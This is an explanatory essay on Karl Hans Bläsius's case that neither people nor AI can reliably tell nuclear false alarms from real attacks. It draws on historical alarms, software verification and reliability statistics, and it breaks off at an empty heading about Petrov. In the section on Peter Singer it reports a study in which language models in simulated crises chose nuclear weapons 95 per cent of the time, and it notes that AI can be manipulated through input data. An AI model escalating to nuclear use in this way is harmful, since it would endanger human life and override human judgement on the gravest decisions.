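# Karl Hans Bläsius on the limits of AI reliability in safety-critical military decisions

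## Bläsius's position and the case for AI in nuclear early warning

Karl Hans Bläsius is a retired German professor of computer science who has warned since the 1980s that a computer error could start a nuclear war. He writes about early-warning systems, the sensors, computers and staff meant to detect a nuclear missile attack before it lands. These systems sometimes report an attack when there is none. Bläsius, whose most frequent co-author on the subject is his former doctoral supervisor Jörg Siekmann, argues that neither people nor machines can reliably tell a false alarm from a real one in the minutes available. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made this argument more important, because shorter warning times and growing amounts of sensor data push armed forces towards automation. Some analysts think AI could make a mistaken launch less likely. Others expect people to keep making the launch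 decision and see the danger elsewhere.

### From the sensor to the head of state

Early warning systems use radar, satellites and listening devices at sea that follow submarines and ships, according to bidt's *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, a summary from a Bavarian research institute. In the American system, satellites detect a launch within seconds and track the missile while its engines burn. Forward-placed radars then track it independently once it comes over the horizon. Sankaran (2019) writes in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* that staff at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, then judge the data against the political situation and pass an assessment up the chain of command to the president.

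Before the raw signal reaches the staff, software has to classify the object as a missile or something harmless, such as a satellite, burning debris or a flock of birds, and work out its speed, altitude and direction. Bläsius and Siekmann (2021) point out in *KI in militärischen Frühwarnsystemen* (AI in military early-warning systems) that missiles travel too fast for people to do this unaided.

An alarm then moves up through a series of levels. Writing in FIfF-Kommunikation (2023), the journal of a German association of computer scientists for peace, the same two authors took figures for the American system from a report to the US Senate. Between January 1979 and June 1980, signs of a threat triggered the first of three levels 147 times. Five cases reached the second level, a "Threat Assessment Conference". In one, a radar mistook a rocket body in low orbit for an incoming missile. In another,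 a test program fed a simulated mass attack into NORAD's warning system without the operators' knowledge. The third case arose from a Soviet submarine exercise, when one of four missiles seemed to be heading for the United States. The last two came three days apart in June 1980, when a faulty chip put other values where a message should have held zeros and the system reported a mass attack. Both sides can cite this record, since serious errors recurred within eighteen months from quite different causes, but none of them led to a launch.

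All of this happens while the missile is in the air. Sankaran puts the flight time at 8 to 35 minutes, depending on the trajectory. Detection, classification and staff conferences use up part of that time, and the head of state has the rest to decide. Sankaran quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who thought that the system reduces the leader's role "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors".

Deterrence does not in itself require such haste. The large nuclear powers have a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of their weapons would survive a nuclear attack for them to retaliate. They can therefore wait for the impact, learn beyond doubt whether the attack was real, and still destroy the attacker. The minutes before impact become critical only under launch on warning, the practice of firing one's own missiles in response to a reported attack before the incoming ones hit. Bläsius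 and Siekmann write that nuclear powers built their early-warning computers so that these states could still respond if an attack threatened the second-strike capability itself.

Staack, Bläsius and Schwalb (2022), in *The Risk of Accidental Nuclear War and the War in Ukraine*, published four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, gave four reasons why a leader who could wait might decide not to. Striking back at once is easier and more effective than striking back after a hit. A leader who already expects an attack will more readily believe the warning. The country may be in such distress that its leadership is considering nuclear weapons anyway. And the head of state may want to order the retaliation in person, since he or she might not survive to do it later. Three of these reasons are strongest in a crisis, when a false alarm is also most likely to look real, so the commitment to wait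 is least dependable then.

New weapons may shorten the interval further. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, puts the traditional window for verifying a strike and weighing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes and expects hypersonic glide weapons to cut it to less than ten. These weapons fly little faster than older intercontinental missiles, but they manoeuvre around sensors, so the defender sees them later. However, a leader would already have had less than eight minutes on the shortest of Sankaran's trajectories.

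### A computer scientist on nuclear war

Bläsius came to this subject from AI research. According to bidt's short biography, *Prof. Dr. Karl Hans Bläsius*, he studied mathematics, physics and computer science in Aachen and completed a doctorate in AI at Kaiserslautern in 1986. His supervisor, Siekmann, later co-founded the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. After jobs at AEG, IBM and a university in Dortmund, Bläsius taught knowledge-based systems at Trier University of Applied Sciences from 1990 to 2017. His research there was on document analysis software, which interprets the contents of documents, and start-ups used some of this work. Like an early warning system, a program that reads invoices must interpret imperfect signals, but its mistakes are easier to correct because a clerk can fix a misread invoice the next day.

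Bläsius took up early warning in 1983, when it worried many of his colleagues. According to FIfF-Kommunikation (2021), the prospect of automatic early-warning systems in Europe was a main reason computer scientists founded the association behind the journal in 1984. They feared the combination of short warning times and large, error-ridden software. *Computergestützte Frühwarn- und Entscheidungssysteme* (Bläsius and Siekmann, 1987), published in the German computing journal *Informatik-Spektrum*, discusses computer-aided warning and decision systems at length.

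As AI spread, Bläsius and Siekmann returned to the subject. In *Unintended nuclear war* (2021), they asked whether AI would make early-warning systems safer against false alarms, and they answered the question in full in a longer German article the same year. Bläsius, Schwalb and Staack (2022) combined technical and political contributions in *Künstliche Intelligenz und nukleare Bedrohungen* (Artificial intelligence and nuclear threats). Reiner Schwalb is a retired brigadier general who served as German defence attaché in Moscow, and Michael Staack teaches international relations. Both belong to the initiative Bläsius founded, whose website is called "Atomkrieg aus Versehen" (nuclear war by mistake).

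In February 2026 Springer published his book *Künstliche Intelligenz und Krieg* (Artificial intelligence and war). This account of the book relies on a review that quotes it at length, Marischka's *Wahrscheinlichkeiten dauerhaft größer Null* (Probabilities permanently greater than zero, 2026), written for a German association critical of militarisation. Marischka praises the clarity of the chapters on symbolic AI, the older kind of program that works with explicit rules and facts. He also notes that Bläsius declines to explain neural networks, the systems behind most current AI, which learn patterns from examples, and refers readers to the internet instead. That is a real gap in a book about present-day military AI, but it weakens the nuclear argument less, because that argument depends mostly on the data and time available, whatever method is used.

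### The thesis

Bläsius and Siekmann conclude in their longer 2021 article that neither people nor machines can judge an alarm without error in so short a time, mainly because of the data. The data are uncertain because the rules for inferring a missile from a signal hold only with some probability, vague because properties such as brightness and size apply by degrees, and incomplete because some signals may never appear, for instance when a steerable missile evades detection. Automatic recognition also often rests on hundreds of features, and the system can seldom give a simple explanation, so staff with only a few minutes to check its reasoning can do little more than believe the output.

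Bläsius and Siekmann endorse the common demand that a human being make military decisions, but doubt that it settles much in nuclear early warning. They do not claim that people generally judge alarms better than machines, or the reverse, and they offer a case on each side. In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew that was expecting an American attack mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile and shot it down. Bläsius and Siekmann suggest that a machine might have done better, because the size of the radar signal indicated that it was not a cruise missile and a computer could have checked flight plans in time. Their opposing case is the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 rightly dismissed a satellite alarm that a machine might have accepted. Both cases rest on conjecture about what a machine would have done, as Bläsius and Siekmann's wording makes clear, but they are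 enough to show why a general ranking of people and machines would be hard to defend.

They conclude that the survival of humanity must not depend on the decision of one person or one machine. They therefore consider launch on warning unacceptable in principle, whether people, machines or both together decide, and hold that AI cannot make it acceptable.

That argument rests on the factual premise that errors remain possible and the moral premise that nobody may stake the survival of humanity on a hurried judgement. Better software alone would not refute it, since a system that made half as many mistakes would still make some. The moral premise is easiest to accept for a state whose forces would clearly survive a first strike. A state that doubts its forces would survive faces a harder choice, because if it waits, it might lose the means to retaliate, and with them its deterrent. Bläsius and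 Siekmann mention this case as the origin of launch on warning but do not discuss it further.

Bläsius puts the factual premise more sharply in the book. Marischka quotes his maxim that an event whose probability stays above zero permanently is certain to happen, and that the only question is when. If a mistaken nuclear war has the same independent probability *p* every year, the probability of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an illustrative *p* of one per cent, that is about 39 per cent over fifty years and 63 per cent over a hundred, and it approaches certainty over time. But for the maxim to hold, the yearly risk has to stay above some fixed level. If it began at one per cent and halved every year, the total probability would never exceed two per cent, even though the yearly risk would never reach zero. The maxim therefore holds for a world that keeps its present arsenals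 and alert practices indefinitely, but not for one that keeps cutting the risk, as Bläsius wants governments to do.

### What he grants AI, and what he proposes

Bläsius accepts AI as an aid to military reconnaissance, and he and Siekmann regard automatic classification of flying objects as indispensable. The 2021 article also sees some use in Preview, a project that the German armed forces began in 2018 to forecast crises and wars from news, trade figures, intelligence and social media. But it warns of a particular misuse, in which officials assessing a missile alarm consult such a system, find that it predicts war, and take the alarm for genuine. Marischka reports that the book places great hopes in self-driving cars, which could reduce accidents, and allows that autonomous weapons could become more accurate and cause less collateral damage. Bläsius distinguishes between uses of AI by the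 size of the possible loss, since errors in ordinary weapons usually have limited effects, while an error in nuclear early warning could kill nearly everyone.

Bläsius proposes political remedies. He and Siekmann call for more trust, communication and cooperation between nuclear powers; agreements to reduce nuclear weapons and change their alert status; a better exchange of information about early warning; and a ban on automatic decisions to use nuclear weapons. Only the ban concerns automation directly, and the other measures would have made sense in 1983. Of those, the proposal to change alert status is closest to the thesis, because forces that cannot fire within minutes cannot launch on warning. Staack and colleagues also recommend direct contact between military leaderships, citing the calls that General Mark Milley, then the top American officer, made to his Chinese counterparts during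 the transition from Trump to Biden.

The book gives reasons to doubt that a ban on automatic decisions would hold. In passages that Marischka quotes, Bläsius writes that arms control can hardly restrain military AI, because anyone can copy software, encrypt it and send it across a border, and because learning systems keep changing. Inspectors can count missiles, but it would be much harder for them to verify that no program decides whether to launch after an alarm.

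### Could AI buy time or argue for restraint?

The most direct challenge to Bläsius comes from analysts who share his fear of false alarms but think AI could help prevent them. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, written for the London institute Chatham House, Messmer (2025) argues that an AI model can recognise patterns faster than a person and analyse more data. Using it in early warning could therefore give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate. AI would not change a missile's flight time, so the extra time would have to come from earlier detection or faster processing. If a leader has six minutes, even two more would matter a great deal and might allow a call to the other side.

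Sankaran doubts that AI would improve early warning much, because the American system is already fast and highly automated. He expects only small gains in speed and quality. Messmer argues that AI would reduce the danger if it really did extend the time for decision, but she also sees problems. A neural network may report an attack that is not happening, its operators may be unable to find out why, and there is little data from nuclear crises on which to train it.

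Sankaran would use AI differently. He argues that engineers have long tried to relieve the stress of having too much information and too little time, but have not addressed the fear of starting a nuclear war by mistake. To address that fear, he proposes an algorithm that would look for evidence that an alarm is false and present the case for restraint to the decision-maker. Developers would train it on past false alarms and system failures, and it would assess new alerts from more than a technical perspective. He models it on people who distrusted the data in front of them, such as Petrov and Leonard Perroots, an American general who in 1983 chose not to raise the readiness of US forces when parts of the Soviet military went on alert during a NATO exercise. An official review later called Perroots's decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", and Sankaran would like such restraint to depend less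 on luck.

This is a stronger proposal than faster detection because its errors are safer. If the algorithm wrongly classifies a real attack as a false alarm, a state with a second-strike capability loses the chance to fire first but can still retaliate. But the proposal has two weaknesses. There are few past false alarms for machine learning to use, and the next one may have a new cause, since the five American cases had four different causes. A leader might also take the lack of a false-alarm finding as confirmation of an attack, in which case a tool meant to encourage restraint would add to the pressure to launch. Bläsius could welcome the tool and keep his conclusion, since it would make a mistake less likely but leave launch on warning in place.

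### Will governments let machines decide?

Peter W. Singer, an American writer on military technology, thinks much of the debate is about the wrong danger. In a widely reported study, researchers at King's College London found that language models in simulated crises resorted to nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. Singer replies that no government is likely to put a model in that position. AI systems can still be manipulated through their input data, and nobody has training data from a nuclear war. American law and an understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi also already point towards human control. Singer's main argument is that elected leaders would not give up the gravest decision of their lives, and that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power. In China, one man holds authority over nuclear weapons, and a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals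 from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

Singer also thinks militaries have little need for AI here. They want it for repeatedly finding and striking moving targets, whereas nuclear planners have mostly chosen their large, fixed targets in advance. He worries about AI's effect on decision-makers. He argues that an AI arms race makes governments feel less secure, that deception and overconfidence lead them to misjudge one another, and that weapons that use AI to manoeuvre leave them less time to think. He therefore wants arms control to focus on hypersonic delivery systems.

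His political argument is persuasive for a decision to start a nuclear war, but less so for retaliation, where a government may fear that nobody will be left to give the order. The Soviet Union reportedly built a system for that case, Perimeter, which Bläsius's book describes as allegedly able to launch a massive retaliatory strike without human control under certain conditions. Bläsius and Siekmann also report that some people already call for AI that would assess an alarm and trigger the counterstrike on its own, because they think human decisions take too long. These calls are not policy, and Singer may well be right that they will have no effect.

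Even so, the two positions are closer than Singer's title suggests. Bläsius and Singer both see the shrinking time for human decision as a central danger, but they disagree about how much a human decision is worth once machines have prepared it. Singer is confident that leaders would not blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. Under launch on warning, however, a leader may have little basis for a separate judgement, because the news of the attack itself comes through the sensors and the software that classified their signals. A president could therefore keep sole authority to launch, as Singer expects, and still act on a machine's mistake.

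Research outside the nuclear field can help to settle how much danger remains. Bläsius holds that nobody can build such a complex system without errors, and it is debatable whether engineers could show that the software is correct. Even correct software would have to work from sensor readings and political context, which may not allow a sound judgement. If they sometimes do not, safety depends on whether the people who receive the result can check it in time.

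## Whether the software can be proved or tested free of errors

Bläsius's first reason for thinking that errors remain possible is the size of the programs. He and Siekmann put the software at NORAD's command centre at about ten million lines of code in 1983, and add that the systems have become much more complex since. They consider such installations prone to error, like any large combination of software and hardware. bidt's summary goes further and calls it impossible to build such a system without errors. No theorem proves this generalisation, but it rests on solid experience. Menzel and Stephan, in *Programmverifikation und Künstliche Intelligenz* (Program verification and artificial intelligence), write that a large program hardly ever works without error when its programmers first hand it over. They also think that some situations demand complete correctness, so they regard formal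 verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification, as indispensable in the long run.

Aviation and banking also depend on huge programs, and people trust them. According to Bläsius and Siekmann, the difference from a nuclear warning system is that such technology can become reliable through trial and error. Their example is a Tesla whose software mistook a truck's tarpaulin for open road. After a serious accident, engineers removed the fault and the classification methods became more robust. The damage was limited and people could learn from it, but an all-out nuclear war would leave no such opportunity. Nobody can stage a real attack to test the warning system either, so engineers have to use simulations.

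This argument is stronger for some errors than for others. Early-warning systems run continuously on live sensor data, so every peaceful day tests under realistic conditions whether they raise false alarms. A false alarm that the staff recognise in time does little harm, and engineers can correct its cause. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 were tests of this kind. There has been no comparable test in a real mass attack, or of a false alarm during a war between nuclear powers, the conditions in which a mistake would be hardest to survive.

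### Parnas on missile defence

Computer scientists had a very similar argument in the 1980s. In 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", and the Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), popularly called "Star Wars". David Parnas, who had spent more than eight years working on real-time software for military aircraft, joined a panel advising on SDI's computers. He resigned in June 1985 and submitted eight short essays with his resignation. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) said he thought nobody could build trustworthy software for SDI, though he stressed that he had no general objection to military research. The software's first required function was to give rapid and reliable warning of attack.

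Parnas first contrasted software with the products of older kinds of engineering. A bridge bends a little more under a little more weight. Engineers can describe this continuous behaviour mathematically, and by testing a few loads they learn much about the loads in between. A program has an enormous number of separate states, and a tiny change in the input can send it down a completely different path. Computer chips have many states too, but they consist largely of copies of small circuits that engineers can test exhaustively, and software lacks this repetition.

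Programmers of a missile defence would have to make assumptions about missiles and decoys that the enemy could change on the day of battle. An attack might knock out some of the sensors and communication lines, and nobody could predict which. Programmers could not test the software realistically beforehand and would have no time to repair it during the war. Parnas contrasted this with the way military software usually becomes reliable, through repairs in the field. The armed forces flew programmers to Navy ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam soldiers' computer trucks had debugging notes on the walls. He called programming "a trial and error craft", and Bläsius and Siekmann later made the same point with the Tesla. *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, published in Scientific American in December 1985, likewise warned that reliable software for such a defence "may be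 impossible".

*Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft from the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, argues that Parnas went too far, because "no law of computer science" rules out verifying even the most complex programs. That is correct, since theorists have shown that no single procedure can settle the correctness of every possible program, but this does not rule out a proof for a particular one. But Parnas's claim was practical. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines that performed neat mathematical tasks, and he did not expect twenty more years of research to make the SDI software feasible.

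His argument applies only partly to early warning, because a warning system does not have to steer weapons in a battle and operates for decades before any attack. The parts that apply best concern unknown enemy weapons and the lack of a test that realistically simulates an attack.

### What a proof can establish

Twenty-four years later, a group in Australia proved the correctness of an operating-system kernel, the core program that decides which other programs may use the memory and the processor. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, Klein and colleagues (2009) gave a precise description of what the kernel should do in every situation and proved that its C code never does anything the description forbids. A proof assistant, a computer program called Isabelle, checked every step. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel cannot crash or carry out an unsafe operation.

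The proof covered 8,700 lines of C. Testing and use in student projects had already exposed 16 defects in that code, and the proof exposed another 144. Klein and colleagues assumed the correctness of the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, and of the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code. Later work extended the proof to the machine instructions, so users no longer had to trust the compiler.

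The general claim that "software cannot be verified" is therefore false. But NORAD's software, at ten million lines, was more than a thousand times as long as seL4. The proof for seL4 took about 11 person-years, not counting work on general tools. At that rate, a proof for ten million lines would take more than 12,000 person-years. The effort might also grow faster than the code, because large programs have more parts that affect one another.

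AI may sharply reduce the work of proving software correct. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build a verification tool called vibecheck in two months. It placed second among 13 tools in VNN-COMP, an annual contest in proving properties of neural networks, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Building a verifier is a different job from verifying a large warning system. Still, proofs are a promising use for AI because a checker such as Isabelle can reject a faulty step whether a person or an AI wrote it. If AI could write both the code and the proof, the software's size might stop being the main obstacle.

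A proof shows that a program does what its specification requires. If the specification is wrong or incomplete, the program can satisfy it and still cause a disaster. In 1985, when people expected computers to generate programs from a description of the task, Parnas replied that this would be "no help at all" for the Strategic Defense Initiative, because nobody had the information to write a description they could trust.

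A proof of the software could have prevented only some of the five serious American alarms of 1979 and 1980. It could have kept the simulated attack out of the live system if somebody had specified that test data must never reach the operators' screens, since a verified kernel is good at keeping programs apart. Borning's *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* describes the alarm caused by a faulty chip at 1:26 in the morning on 3 June 1980, when a display at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. A proof that assumes working hardware does not cover a broken chip, though a specification could require the software to check messages for corruption. In the alarms involving the rocket body and the Soviet exercise, the sensors had detected real objects, and the difficulty was judging what they meant, which no proof about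 the code would have settled.

Kreowski and Lye (2021) argue more generally, in *Künstliche Intelligenz zieht in den Krieg* (Artificial intelligence goes to war), that computers can do what formal rules can describe, and that war hardly follows such rules. This is too sweeping for early warning as a whole, since physics describes the flight of a ballistic missile very well. The argument is more convincing when applied to judging whether a launch is an exercise, an accident or an attack.

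### Why neural networks are harder

In an ordinary program, each part has a task that the programmer can state and a proof can refer to. A neural network's behaviour comes from its parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training, and a single parameter usually has no task that anyone can name. But the network is still a mathematical function, and researchers can prove statements about what it computes.

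The most common statement to prove is local robustness. The researcher takes one input *x*, for example a picture that the network classifies correctly, and tries to prove that the network gives the same answer for every picture whose pixels each differ from those of *x* by at most a small amount *ε*. There are too many such pictures to test one by one, so a typical verifier calculates limits that the values in each layer of the network cannot exceed, using the limits from the layer before. If the final limits are too loose to give an answer, it splits the problem into smaller cases and calculates again. The number of cases can grow so quickly that the verifier runs out of time.

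The 2026 competition used 553 networks and 3,618 problems. The smallest networks had about 100 parameters, and the largest, an image classifier called VGGNet16, had 138 million. A problem's inclusion does not mean that any tool solved it, since a tool can run out of time and score nothing. Ladner and colleagues still describe the verification of neural networks as an open problem.

A network that classifies radar or infrared signals could well be smaller than VGGNet16, so size alone need not rule out verification. The difficulty is again specifying what to prove. Some of the competition's networks, each with about 13,000 parameters and only five inputs, help aircraft avoid collisions. Engineers can specify what such a network must never advise in terms of distance, direction and speed. Nobody can write a comparable formula for "a real attack" that fits every sensor pattern an attack could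 produce and no other. If someone could, the warning system could use that formula instead of learning from examples.

Proving local robustness is a poor substitute for proving that the software is free of errors. A robustness proof could usefully show that a slight change in brightness will not make the network mistake a particular recorded reflection of sunlight for a missile. But it covers only signals close to that recording, and the next false alarm may look quite different. A robust network can also be wrong, since one that answered "no attack" to every input would be perfectly robust but would miss every real attack.

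Verification partly addresses one of Bläsius's complaints. Bläsius and Siekmann write that nobody can estimate what effect programmers' choices of features, priorities or training data will have in a particular alarm. A verifier can sometimes estimate this for a finished network and a precisely described range of signals, but not for alarms that nobody has thought to describe.

The proofs also depend on assumptions about the computer. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, whereas real computers round numbers. Rounding can change the network's answer for a signal very close to the boundary between two classes. The organisers tightened their rules in 2026 because under the old ones two contradictory verdicts on the same problem could both have counted as correct.

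### How much testing can show

Where no proof is available, engineers have to rely on tests, and statistics limits what they can conclude from them. If a system has an unknown probability *p* of failing each test, and the tests are independent, its chance of passing *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 3/*n*, that chance is about 5 per cent, so after *n* tests without a failure, an engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence that *p* is below about 3/*n*. Showing with that confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

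Even an error rate of one in a thousand would be high for early warning. In 1979 and 1980 the American system reached its first alarm level roughly a hundred times a year, so a machine that misjudged one in a thousand such cases would make a mistake about once every ten years. The historical record also gives only weak assurance. Sixty years without a mistaken nuclear launch, treated as sixty independent and similar trials, would rule out only a yearly risk above about 5 per cent. The true risk may be far lower, but sixty years without a catastrophe are too few to establish that.

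Engineers ran into this problem in aviation, where the target for the most critical systems is about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the same rule, showing that a system meets this target would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340,000 years if only one system is tested. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that tests cannot establish such low rates. They argued that running several programs written by separate teams does not solve the problem, because nobody can assume that the programs fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar result in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If a program has run for a certain time without failing, and there is no other evidence about it, it has only about an even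 chance of running that long again without failing.

A computer could run three million simulated alarms, enough to support a failure rate below one in a million, but that figure would hold only for alarms like the simulated ones. Sunlight, moonlight and flocks of birds have all caused errors in early-warning systems. Designers who overlook such a disturbance when they write the warning software will probably leave it out of the simulator too, and real signals may differ from simulated ones in other ways. Every substantial change to the software also makes earlier tests weaker evidence, because those tests were run on a different program.

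Neither proofs nor tests can show that a very large system is free of errors, so some engineers would keep its critical parts small. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson (2019), a professor of aeronautics at MIT, credits the avoidance of nuclear catastrophe so far to conservative techniques and to keeping unnecessarily complex software out of critical functions. She now wants less technology in nuclear command systems, and engineering that considers people and organisations as well as machines. By that standard, a small verified program that keeps test data off the operators' screens would be easy to justify, but a neural network that decides whether a signal is a missile would need a much stronger case.

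## Whether a machine can judge an alarm from uncertain and incomplete data

Even a faultless program has to draw its conclusions from sensor data. To explain how such conclusions go wrong, Bläsius and Siekmann start with a rule that always holds: if x is a child of y and y is a child of z, then x is a grandchild of z. A computer that applies this rule to true facts gets true results. Most everyday knowledge is weaker. The owner of a car is usually the person using it, but the owner's child may be driving, or the car may belong to a company. Bläsius and Siekmann call such a rule uncertain because it holds only with some probability. The rule that a heavy car uses a lot of fuel is vague, because "heavy" and "a lot" have no sharp limits. A program can express how far such a word applies as a number between 0 (false) and 1 (true). To illustrate incomplete information, they describe someone who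 knows only that an animal is a bird and assumes that it can fly, which is wrong if the bird is an ostrich.

AI researchers have methods for reasoning under all these conditions. Some attach probabilities to statements and calculate with them. Others let the program draw the typical conclusion and withdraw it if it contradicts other information the program has. But a program can detect a false conclusion automatically only if there is such a contradiction. It will keep assuming that the ostrich flies if nothing in its data contradicts this.

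Some false alarms contain a contradiction. During the chip failure of 3 June 1980, one American display showed 220 intercontinental missiles that "had already impacted", according to a reconstruction by the research website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023). Nothing had hit the United States, so a simple check could have caught the error. Other false alarms are much harder to detect this way. On 3 October 1979, the radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon registered a rocket body as a missile, according to the National Security Archive. The object was real and incoming, so the radar's data may have fitted a missile quite well.

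Bläsius and Siekmann expect more such cases, because drones, satellites and burning space debris add to the objects a system must tell apart. Signals may also be missing, because steerable missiles can avoid sensors and manufacturers sell jamming equipment, such as Kalaetron Attack, meant to prevent detection by enemy air defences. Vagueness seems the least serious of these problems for sensors, since an instrument measures brightness as an exact number and engineers can set a limit. It matters more for political judgements, such as how hostile a government has become.

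### Recall, precision and the base rate

A detector typically gives each signal a score and reports an attack when the score passes a threshold. Bläsius's 2026 book, as Marischka describes it, explains the effect of this threshold using two measures, recall and precision. Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector finds, and precision is the share of reported attacks that are real. With a lower threshold, the detector misses fewer attacks but reports more harmless signals as attacks. A higher threshold has the opposite effect. A state with a second-strike capability could accept a fairly high threshold.

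The designers of the first American missile-warning radars, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), planned for a recall of 99 per cent, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force history. How far anyone should believe an alarm also depends on the base rate, the probability of an attack before anyone looks at the sensor report.

Some invented figures show how much. Suppose a detector has a recall *r* of 0.99, and in any period without an attack it raises a false alarm with a probability *f* of 1 in 100,000. In calm times the base rate *b* is 1 in 10 million per period. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alarm is real:

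*P* = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The probability that an alarm is real is about 1 per cent, because in 10 million periods there will be on average one attack, which the detector will almost certainly find, and about a hundred false alarms. Suppose that in a crisis the base rate rises to 1 in 1,000. In 100,000 such periods there would be on average a hundred attacks, of which the detector would find 99, and one false alarm. An alarm from the same detector would then have a probability of about 99 per cent of being real.

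A leader who trusts an alarm more in a crisis is therefore reasoning correctly, provided that the base rate is right. But nobody can measure the base rate, because there has never been a nuclear missile attack to count. It has to come from political judgement, and an error in that judgement makes the result wrong too. If the true crisis rate in the example were 1 in a million, the probability that the alarm was real would be only 9 per cent, but a leader who assumed a rate of 1 in 1,000 would put it at 99 per cent.

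Bläsius and Siekmann describe how such an overestimate could arise. When an alarm coincides with other events, the people assessing it look for a common cause. If they find a plausible one, they may accept the alarm as real even though the events merely happened at the same time. A machine that ignored the political situation would lose the best reason for doubting an alarm in peacetime, but one that considered it would have to rely on uncertain, vague and incomplete information.

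### A second sensor

More sensors can help a great deal. If a second detector of the same quality also reports an attack, and its errors are independent of the first one's, the probability of a real attack in calm times rises from 1 per cent to about 99.9 per cent. The chance of two false alarms in the same period is then 1 in 10 billion. The table uses the same invented figures for several combinations.

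| What the detectors report | Calm: attack is real | Crisis: attack is real |
|---|---|---|
| One detector, an attack | 1% | 99% |
| Two independent detectors, both an attack | 99.9% | over 99.999% |
| Two independent detectors, only one an attack | 0.01% | 50% |
| Both an attack, but one in ten false alarms affects both | 9% | 99.9% |

The last row shows why independence matters. If a tenth of the first detector's false alarms have a cause that also triggers the second, such as a shared computer or the same misleading object, most of the benefit in calm times disappears. Bläsius and Siekmann say that nobody can guarantee a check against several independent sources. They are thinking mainly of signals that fail to appear, and the figures support their concern there too. In the crisis example, silence from a good second detector reduces the probability of an attack from 99 per cent to 50.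 If the enemy's missiles could evade that detector half the time, the same silence would reduce it only to 98 per cent.

Past alarms have ended because sensors detected no attack. In November 1979, when a simulated attack entered NORAD's live system, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told by telephone at three in the morning of 250 Soviet missiles, and then of 2,200. The former CIA director Robert Gates, quoted in the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), wrote that a third call, one minute before Brzezinski meant to wake the president, reported that other warning systems had detected no launches. In June 1980, too, commanders could call off further action because satellites and radars showed nothing unusual. Both alarms began in computers and communications equipment rather than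 in the sensors, so the sensors provided an independent check. They would be a weaker check on an alarm that started with a real object in the sky. The Archive also summarises the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that a Soviet missile test at the same moment, or serious political tension, might have led officials to launch bombers "or worse".

According to the publisher's description of Bläsius's new book, listed on AbeBooks, AI systems will be unable to decide with certainty however good they become. This is right in the strict sense, because if an attack and a harmless event produce the same data, no algorithm can tell them apart from those data alone. Better sensors can sometimes supply data that distinguish them. The claim rules out certainty but gives no error rate, and a machine could still be far more accurate than those of 1980.

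### The moon over Greenland

Bläsius and Siekmann use three historical cases to compare human and machine judgement. In a 2021 article in English, they describe an alarm on 5 October 1960, when American staff decided that a reported missile attack on the United States could not be real because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was on a state visit to New York.

Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, explains that the alarm arose when the BMEWS radar at Thule in Greenland picked up its own waves reflected from the rising moon. NORAD received a report of a massive attack with a certainty of 99.9 per cent. The radar had correctly detected something big coming over the horizon where a Soviet attack would appear. None of its designers had thought of the moon, although, according to Ray's summary, the Air Force had required them to reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric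 phenomena.

Ray's history also explains why the system so easily gave a false alarm. The site had reached its initial operating capability on 1 October, four days before the alarm, and still needed its final calibration and tests. The plans included a second type of radar, which would track single objects and reduce false alarms, but the Air Force had left it out of the first phase to save money. Workers completed Thule's first tracking radar in July 1961.

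Khrushchev's part in the story is harder to confirm. Wright does not mention him, and notes that some accounts have the staff calmly checking the system while others describe a "sense of panic". The National Security Archive says only that people quickly understood that the report was false. In popular retellings such as Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, Air Marshal Roy Slemon, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, asks his intelligence chief where Khrushchev is. Khrushchev was attending the United Nations, not making a state visit. Commonplace Facts (2025), another popular account, lists further reasons to doubt the alarm. The reported distance did not match the Soviet launch sites, the computer could not predict where the missiles would land, and it counted about a thousand of them when American intelligence believed the Soviet Union had four.

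If these details are right, the case is weaker evidence for human judgement than it appears. A program could have compared the distance and the number of missiles with known values, and somebody could have entered Khrushchev's travel plans. The staff's advantage was that they could use a fact nobody had listed beforehand as relevant. They were also lucky to have such a fact, since a Soviet leader is usually in Moscow.

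### Petrov's five missiles

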